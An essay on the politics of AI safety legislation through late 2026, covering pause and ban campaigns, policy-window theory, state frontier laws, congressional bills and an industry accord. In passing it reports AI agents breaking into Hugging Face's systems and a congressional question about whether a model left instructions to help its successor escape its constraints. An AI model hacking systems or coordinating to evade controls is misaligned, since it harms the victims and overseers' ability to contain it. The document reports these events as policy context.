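Plain speaking could have a large effect if many legislators privately share the worry but hide it because they think their colleagues don't. Sociologists model this with thresholds. Suppose ten legislators favour a strong law, and each will say so once enough others have. The first needs nobody else, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on. Once the first speaks, the other nine eventually follow. But if the second legislator needs two others instead of one, only the first speaks. Two almost identical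 legislatures could therefore respond very differently to the same speech, which makes it hard to judge plain speaking from a few successes or failures.

Warnings about extinction do not seem to persuade many members of the public to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that there is little strong evidence that years of prominent warnings have increased public interest in AI regulation. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports a randomised trial from March 2026 in which Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, had 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. People were least willing to act after reading about extinction, with a score of 14 out of 100. PauseAI, an international campaign group, held its largest protest in London in February 2026, and about 300 people came.

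Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Social Change Lab's view that social movements "may be particularly well-suited" to AI because the technology changes so fast and affects so much. It suggests that movements could raise several concerns at once.

The trial is a good reason for a mass campaign not to open with extinction. It is a weaker objection to Soares, who also wants officials to understand the danger. A campaign that mobilises people over job losses may get a law about job losses, which would do little to prevent a catastrophe. Advocates who believe extinction is the main risk would also be misleading people, at least by omission, if they never mentioned it.

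### Whether weak laws lead to stronger ones

The case for small wins depends on what happens after the first one. Even people who want a worldwide ban on superintelligence disagree about this. A weak law could help them by forcing companies to publish worrying test results, protecting employees who report dangers, or giving an agency experience monitoring developers. It could also let legislators say they have already dealt with AI. Campaigning for a weak law also takes time, though publicly supporting one takes very little.

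Psychologists have studied a similar effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one. They call it the foot-in-the-door effect. Beaman and colleagues combined the research in 1983 and found mixed results, some in the opposite direction. Those studies also concerned individuals, while a legislature has many members and faces organised lobbying.

The state frontier laws give some support to each side. SB 53 gave Governor Hochul a model for weakening New York's bill, but Illinois later used some of SB 53's text and added audits.

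Even the Illinois sequence does not show that the first laws caused the later one. Public concern about AI was rising throughout and could have produced all three. A better test would compare similar states with and without a weak law to see which later adopted stronger duties, but three frontier laws are too few for this.

### The demand to pause or ban

The demand to stop AI development is a useful test of these ideas because it is very simple and campaigners have pressed it since 2023. It has taken three main forms.

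| Demand | What it asks for | When it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model | After at least six months |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | A prohibition on developing superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | A ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | The ban is permanent; the pause lasts until a new agency has rules in place |

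The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published the 2023 letter. Groups such as PauseAI and the Campaign for AI Safety then began protesting for a moratorium. *Go Mobilize* used the European protests against genetically modified crops in the late 1990s to assess whether protests could bring about an American pause within about five years.

In *Overton window shift amnesia*, Elmore recalls that when she began organising PauseAI US, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her a pause was all but impossible. They said voters did not care enough about AI and that extinction sounded too strange for a mass movement. About three years later, she writes, Americans ranked the danger from AI above abortion and guns, and former senator Mitt Romney called extinction risk the country's "highest and most urgent national priority".

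She thinks people overlook such changes because they remember their views relative to everyone else's. Someone who considers themselves fairly progressive assumes that they always supported gay marriage, even if they opposed it in 2000. Similarly, experts who once dismissed a pause may forget that they did, and then dismiss the next demand with equal confidence.

Elmore shows convincingly that a pause has become easier to discuss, but not that campaigners caused the change, since AI systems also became far more powerful over the same period. She also calls the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models a "partial pause", which stretches the term. The controls restricted who could use the models but did not stop anyone from training more powerful ones.

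Gay marriage is also a favourable example, because that campaign won. The Mackinac Center uses the prohibition of alcohol in the United States as an example of a window that moved the other way. Prohibition was a simple ban with a strong movement behind it. It became law, but virtually no politician now wants it back. Lehman thinks the movement was not strong enough to sustain the policy. An AI ban passed during a period of alarm could also lose support and be repealed.

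The 2025 statement attracted an unusually broad group of signatories. They included Prince Harry, Meghan and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, according to press reports listed in *Superintelligence ban* on Kris Yotam's wiki. This range suggests that support for the demand is not limited to one party, although none of those three had to win an election afterwards.

Almost a year later, on 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban. Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill was introduced that day, although Axios says the full text was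 not yet public.

The bill would be much more complicated than the slogan. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that can "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Sanders told the public that he wanted to ban a mind "smarter than any human". A system that only matched human abilities would fit the bill's definition but not his description.

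The difference might matter immediately. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, or AI with broadly human-level abilities. If he was right, the ban might cover a model that customers were about to use. OpenAI could reply that Astra still fell short of people at many tasks, and someone would have to decide which tasks count.

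A new cabinet-level agency would make such decisions. It would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which presumably means dissolution. Enforcing the one-sentence ban would therefore require something close to a broad framework.

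The Sanders bill would pause advanced AI until the agency had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Late rules would prolong the pause, so companies would have a strong reason to want the agency to succeed quickly. Under the EU's AI Act, by contrast, late standards helped companies because legislators postponed the duties on them.

The politics of the bill's two named sponsors are better evidence of whether it is outside the window than their number, since the AI Kill Switch Act also began with two. Sanders and Casar are both on the left, while the Kill Switch Act had one sponsor from each party. So did the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on the same day as Sanders's announcement. According to Common Dreams, their bill would have NIST publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely. Sanders also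 took little electoral risk, because he won a six-year term in 2024.

Polls make demanding a pause look politically safer than it is. A pause polled well after the 2023 letter, according to Elmore, but "pause" can mean slowing AI down, which most Americans want, or stopping it, which very few do. So a majority can like the general idea while most legislators still think it too risky to put their names on a bill.

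Overton would see this as a reason to keep persuading people, not to give up on the proposal. It also makes the word "window" less useful. Sanders can safely demand a ban, while most members of Congress cannot, or believe they cannot. Calling a ban "outside the window" doesn't show whether the obstacle is voters' opinions, legislators' mistakes about those opinions, or opponents powerful enough to block a popular bill.

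### Measures that governments already want

Persuading the public can take years, and political interest can fall as well as rise. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone gives the example of the international summits that Britain began in November 2023 with the "AI Safety Summit". The Paris meeting in early 2025 was called the "AI Action Summit", and Vice President JD Vance said there that he had not come to talk about AI safety.

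One of Whittlestone's suggestions is to treat the level of interest as fixed and look for measures that reduce the risk while also serving a government's existing aims. She gives three examples:

- A government that wants economic growth can fund protective technology, such as AI that speeds up vaccine development and so reduces the danger from engineered diseases.
- One that cares about national security or innovation can pay specialists to monitor what AI systems are able to do.
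- Any government can prepare for an AI-related emergency, such as a wave of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

She insists that the benefits must be genuine. An advocate who presents a safety rule as a growth policy, knowing it would do little for growth, is misleading people whose trust the advocate needs. This requirement rules out much of what the tactical version of the Overton window allows, because in that version advocates can demand something other than what they really want.

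Her examples avoid most of the argument about credibility, since a minister can support them without accepting any view about extinction. Most also involve spending public money rather than restricting companies, so the industry has less reason to object. But the other aim can take priority over safety. A testing centre that a government funds to help its companies compete may neglect dangers if addressing them would slow those companies down, and its safety work could be cut first when budgets shrink.

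The approach cannot deliver a pause in a country whose government wants its companies to build AI faster than their rivals. Whittlestone therefore recommends also trying to persuade the public, and preparing stronger proposals in case interest returns. Monitoring would also help with those proposals, because a government that cannot tell what a model can do would struggle to enforce a ban on superintelligence.

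## How incidents and elections change what can be enacted

Interest in AI safety rose sharply in the summer of 2026, after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. In political scientists' standard account, whether such interest leads to a law depends on what else is happening at the time.

### Three streams and a window

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, based the account on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he describes three "streams" that run mostly independently:

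- **Problems** are conditions that officials believe they should do something about.
- **Proposals** are ideas that specialists draft, criticise and revise, often for years before anyone in power wants them.
- **Politics** covers elections, the public mood, pressure from interest groups, and who holds office.

A law becomes possible when a recognized problem, an available proposal and favorable politics come together. Kingdon calls this short period a policy window. Someone has to use it by presenting a proposal as the answer to the problem, and he calls such people policy entrepreneurs. Scott Wiener, who sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53 in California, fits the description well.

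Policy windows can open on a schedule, as after an election, or without warning. They close when people think they have dealt with the problem, when the officials who cared about it leave, or when nobody has a workable proposal.

Thomas Birkland studied unscheduled events in *After Disaster* (1997), which covers earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Such events do not reliably produce laws. They matter most when organised groups already have a proposal and can use the event to argue for it. Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill liability for more than a decade before the Exxon Valdez spill of March 1989. The spill ended the deadlock, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in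 August 1990.

If windows are short, they should favour proposals that are already drafted and easy to explain. The invented figures below show why, in weeks.

| Proposal | Drafting | Explaining | Committees and votes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New one-sentence ban | 3 | 1 | 14 | 18 |
| New technical framework | 16 | 6 | 14 | 36 |
| Technical framework drafted in advance | 0 | 6 | 14 | 20 |

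In a window of 24 weeks, the ban and the prepared framework can both pass, but the new framework cannot. Preparing a framework in advance can therefore make up for its complexity. However, a bill written before an incident may not fit what happened, as the AI Kill Switch Act's exclusion for testing shows.

### The window that ChatGPT opened

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, groups worried about advanced AI saw a chance to get laws passed. Leicht (2024) concluded in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* that this window had been "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". SB 1047 had failed, President Biden's executive order was in danger, and the EU's AI Act had used up much political goodwill. He saw only Britain as an exception, because its new government had mostly kept its predecessor's commitments.

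Leicht gives several reasons. Laws against future dangers impose paperwork immediately, while their benefits come later and are hard to see. Advocates had also relied on vivid warnings, especially about AI-designed pathogens, and lost credibility when early evidence suggested the current risk was limited. Finally, the fight over SB 1047 united opponents who had not worked together before, and he expected them to organise faster next time.

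The dates support the prediction that early drafting helps a proposal. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so when ChatGPT appeared, legislators could add duties for general-purpose models to a bill already in progress. SB 1047's sponsor had to start from nothing, and the bill reached the governor's desk 22 months after ChatGPT's release. But the AI Act was by far the most complicated of these measures, so this period gives little support to the idea that a proposal also has to be easy to explain.

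Leicht's reasoning is also circular, because he judges the window's size by how little came out of it and then uses that size to explain why so little did. Moreover, California and New York enacted frontier safety laws in 2025, after the window had supposedly closed, although both laws were weaker than the bills that came before them.

Leicht's practical advice has held up better. He thought advocates should have used the first window to support institutions such as the AI safety institutes, which few people opposed and could advise legislators when danger became more concrete. The American institute outlasted Biden's order under a new name, CAISI, and has unanimous support in the House Science Committee. Leicht also expected medium-sized harms to raise awareness before any catastrophe, with or without a campaign. He conceded that his case for waiting would be weaker if dangerous abilities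 arrived without such warning.

### Bills that were ready before the breach

The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 was a medium-sized harm. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had carried it out. Two days later, Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Broadband Breakfast. The FRONTIER Act was introduced the same day.

The sponsors already had drafts of both bills when the breach became public, so their reaction was not as fast as it looks. The breach gave them a better moment to introduce the bills, as Kingdon's model predicts for proposals that are already drafted. One bill could be explained in a sentence and the other covered three tiers of developers, so simplicity made no visible difference at this stage.

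Legislators were also worried about AI before the breach, so the breach cannot explain all of the activity that followed it. AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a House subcommittee discussion in April at which Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put sensible safeguards in place. By June, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026), Democrats were already split between those who wanted to compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation.

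The breach only partly fits Birkland's definition. It was sudden and suggested that worse could happen, but nobody was hurt and the direct victim was a technology company. The public also had to trust experts to explain what an intrusion into a server meant, whereas after an oil spill people can see dead seabirds on television.

Its effect is easier to see in proposals aimed at hacking by AI agents. The law firm Crowell & Moring lists two that would make developers and operators of agents liable for such incidents. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed one, and Representative Trahan proposed the other. The Stop Rogue AI Act, with its NIST standards for agents, followed in September. Liability and standards are familiar remedies, which probably made these bills quicker to draft than a new licensing scheme would have been.

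In August, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. They also wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, but only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*).

### Companies ask for rules

On 9 September OpenAI called for binding regulation in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). It proposed national safety requirements based on what models can do, with independent assessments and incident reports. The rules would cover only the handful of leading laboratories. OpenAI urged Congress to pass a law before adjourning, even an imperfect one.

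He also endorsed four California bills that the legislature had already passed:

- SB 813, on designating independent organisations to assess AI risks
- AB 1405, on the registration and independence of AI auditors
- SB 1119, on protecting children who use companion chatbots
- AB 1864, on screening orders for synthetic genes

OpenAI had declined to support some of these earlier and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. Endorsing a named bill is better evidence of a changed position than a general call for rules, since anyone can check it. But OpenAI's endorsement came after the legislature had voted, when only the governor's decision remained, and Lehane named no federal bill that OpenAI would support.

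Critics doubted OpenAI's sincerity. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, accused the company of claiming to have supported bills it had lobbied against. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* reports that Leading the Future, the super PAC whose largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had spent more than $8 million that summer to defeat Bores in a congressional primary. A company can support a federal law and also want its toughest critics kept out of Congress, but the two together suggest that OpenAI hoped for a mild law.

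Three days after OpenAI's call, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating with other countries. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the pace needed control. Employees of AI companies made their own appeal in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

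The agreement among executives did not extend to legislation. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, report that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups were sceptical because they feared the talks would let the industry police itself. Speaker Johnson wanted a "partnership" with the companies rather than a large role for himself.

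### The president declines

By mid-September the problem was prominent, and Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers. Kingdon's problem and policy streams had met, but the political stream had not joined them because the people who controlled the agenda opposed a law. President Trump rejected new guardrails and said, according to Axios, that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) cited his opposition and the lack of agreement in Congress as obstacles.

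*Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Johnson to cancel the coming recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. That is less than half of the 218 votes needed for a majority in a full House, and Johnson could ignore the letter. In *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, Everett and Gold (2026) judged on 16 September that the chance of action before the midterm elections was essentially gone. That chance had lasted about eight weeks from OpenAI's disclosure, and the summer recess took up much of that time. Eight weeks is too short to pass almost any bill, simple or complex.

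On 29 September, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence instead. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
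4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.

The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways. On paper, this promise addresses the Hugging Face breach more directly than the AI Kill Switch Act does. But the accord creates no legal duty and provides no common auditor or testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

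The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when administration officials and the companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Illinois, by contrast, does not require its first outside audits until 2028. A voluntary agreement can move this quickly because it faces no veto points and the companies have already accepted its content. A company that misses a date will have broken a promise to the president, but no statute allows the president to punish it.

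The only national measure to come out of the summer's alarm by then was therefore a set of broad principles that needed no vote, not a one-sentence rule or a technical mandate. This counts against the prediction that policy windows favour simple rules, but it is weak evidence about Congress, where the prediction matters most.

### What the midterms changed

The November elections created a more predictable opportunity to pass legislation. Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of government in six more states.

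An NBC exit poll found that more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. Crowell & Moring reports that 56 percent called the subject a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. These results suggest that AI mattered much more to voters than earlier evidence indicated, when they ranked it below inflation and the economy. Both can be true, because a voter can name several major factors.

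The question also combined two subjects, so a person who voted against a data centre near their home and one who feared human extinction would have given the same answer. Data centres may account for much of the total. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters opposed building them in their own communities, and that voters passed dozens of local measures to restrict them. There has been no comparable ballot on frontier audits. The poll shows that candidates can no longer treat AI as an obscure topic, but they can learn little from it about what to enact.

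The elections also brought in legislators with firm proposals. Wiener won a seat in the House and wants independently verified safety standards, with fines for breaking them. William Lawrence, a Michigan Democrat, won a House seat after campaigning against local data centres and calling for a pause on AI development. His victory shows that a candidate can call for a pause and still win, though his campaign focused on the data centres.

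Even with large majorities, Democrats would need Republican votes to legislate. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 members of a full House, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

Democrats will also have to settle who handles AI in Congress. The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026) explains that a committee chair controls hearings and decides which bills reach a vote. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI, which some incoming committee leaders oppose to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not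 said what he prefers.

Outside groups are competing to influence who chairs the committees. Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* describes a letter in which more than 50 organisations asked the party's leaders to choose only chairs who favour binding rules, oppose preempting stronger state laws and refuse money from the industry's super PACs. In FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*, Zoe Lofgren, who expects to lead the House Science Committee, said that AI was one of her priorities but that its politicisation might make legislation trickier.

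### How far each proposal has got

Press coverage of a "wave" of AI legislation can combine proposals at very different stages. The table, current to early December 2026, separates proposals that politicians have only discussed from those they have introduced as bills, passed, or begun to enforce.

| Proposal | Discussed | Introduced | Passed | Enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | July | No | No |
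| FRONTIER Act | Yes | July, now under revision | No | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes | September | No | No |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Yes | September | No | No |
| MONITOR Act | Yes | By 4 December | No | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes, as a draft | No | No | No |
| National AI Charter Act | Yes, as an outline | No | No | No |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Yes | Yes | House only | No |
| Senate permitting bill with data-centre provisions | Yes | September | No, but the Senate voted to advance it | No |
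| White House accord | Yes | Not a bill | Signed, but not a law | No legal penalties |

None of these federal bills had become law. The two that had won a floor vote deal with electricity costs. The TAKE IT DOWN Act is in force, but Congress passed it more than a year before the July breach. On 4 December AP found no clear consensus on which ideas might reach a final bill, and members of Congress still disagreed about preempting state laws.

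A different scandal moved Congress closer to a vote. In late October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials suspected a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of working for China. Members of both parties then pushed to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues, using language from several existing bills. Johnson and Jeffries both supported the idea. The bills were ready, as Kingdon would expect, and their sponsors didn't have to wait for separate votes because Congress passes a defence bill every year. Hostility to China also gave both parties a shared reason to act, which the frontier safety bills lack.

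### Will the attention last?

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) see a lasting change, and in *The strongest AI bills yet* they point to three detailed proposals now before Congress: the revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would displace stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

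The proposals have also become more technical as attention has grown. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before a company releases an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow CAISI to limit how fast a developer's models gain new abilities. If public alarm helped only simple rules, sponsors would presumably be simplifying their bills. But introducing a bill is easy, and none of these bills has yet faced a vote.

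New organisations may keep attention on AI regulation between incidents. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to investigate the causes of AI failures and advise Congress on how to respond. A group called Irreplaceable has begun a campaign, costing at least $1 million, to halt frontier AI development. Nat Purser, who supports mandatory audits, told AP that she was more optimistic about a federal law than she had been a year earlier, because the public was more engaged and states had started to act.

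Other evidence suggests that attention could fade before anyone finishes a complex law. The new chairs have promised investigations of Nvidia, the Justice Department, the Pentagon and the Epstein files, among much else, and each will take up hearings and staff time. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after enactment. If the president signed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028, after voters had chosen his successor.

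Lawmakers may also delay a law because they expect a better opportunity later. Rebecca Kern of The Capitol Forum told Broadband Breakfast that Democrats could push for stronger safeguards in 2027 instead of accepting concessions in the current Congress. Lieu, by contrast, wants a vote on his Kill Switch Act before January. Waiting is reasonable only if attention to the issue lasts.

Congress took almost 17 months to act after the Exxon Valdez spill, even though it had debated similar bills for years. The same interval after OpenAI's disclosure would end in December 2027, so the absence of a law after less than five months is weak evidence for either side.

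Congress is unlikely to lose interest in AI regulation soon after the election, because the new majorities will control the committees for two years even if voters' attention fades. The president's opposition is a bigger obstacle to legislation than fading attention. Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House's March framework, which covers subjects such as protecting children and keeping electricity costs down. That would favour narrow bills on those subjects. Unless another incident changes the politics first, a licensing system for frontier models would still need either the White House to change its position or enough Republican votes to override a veto.
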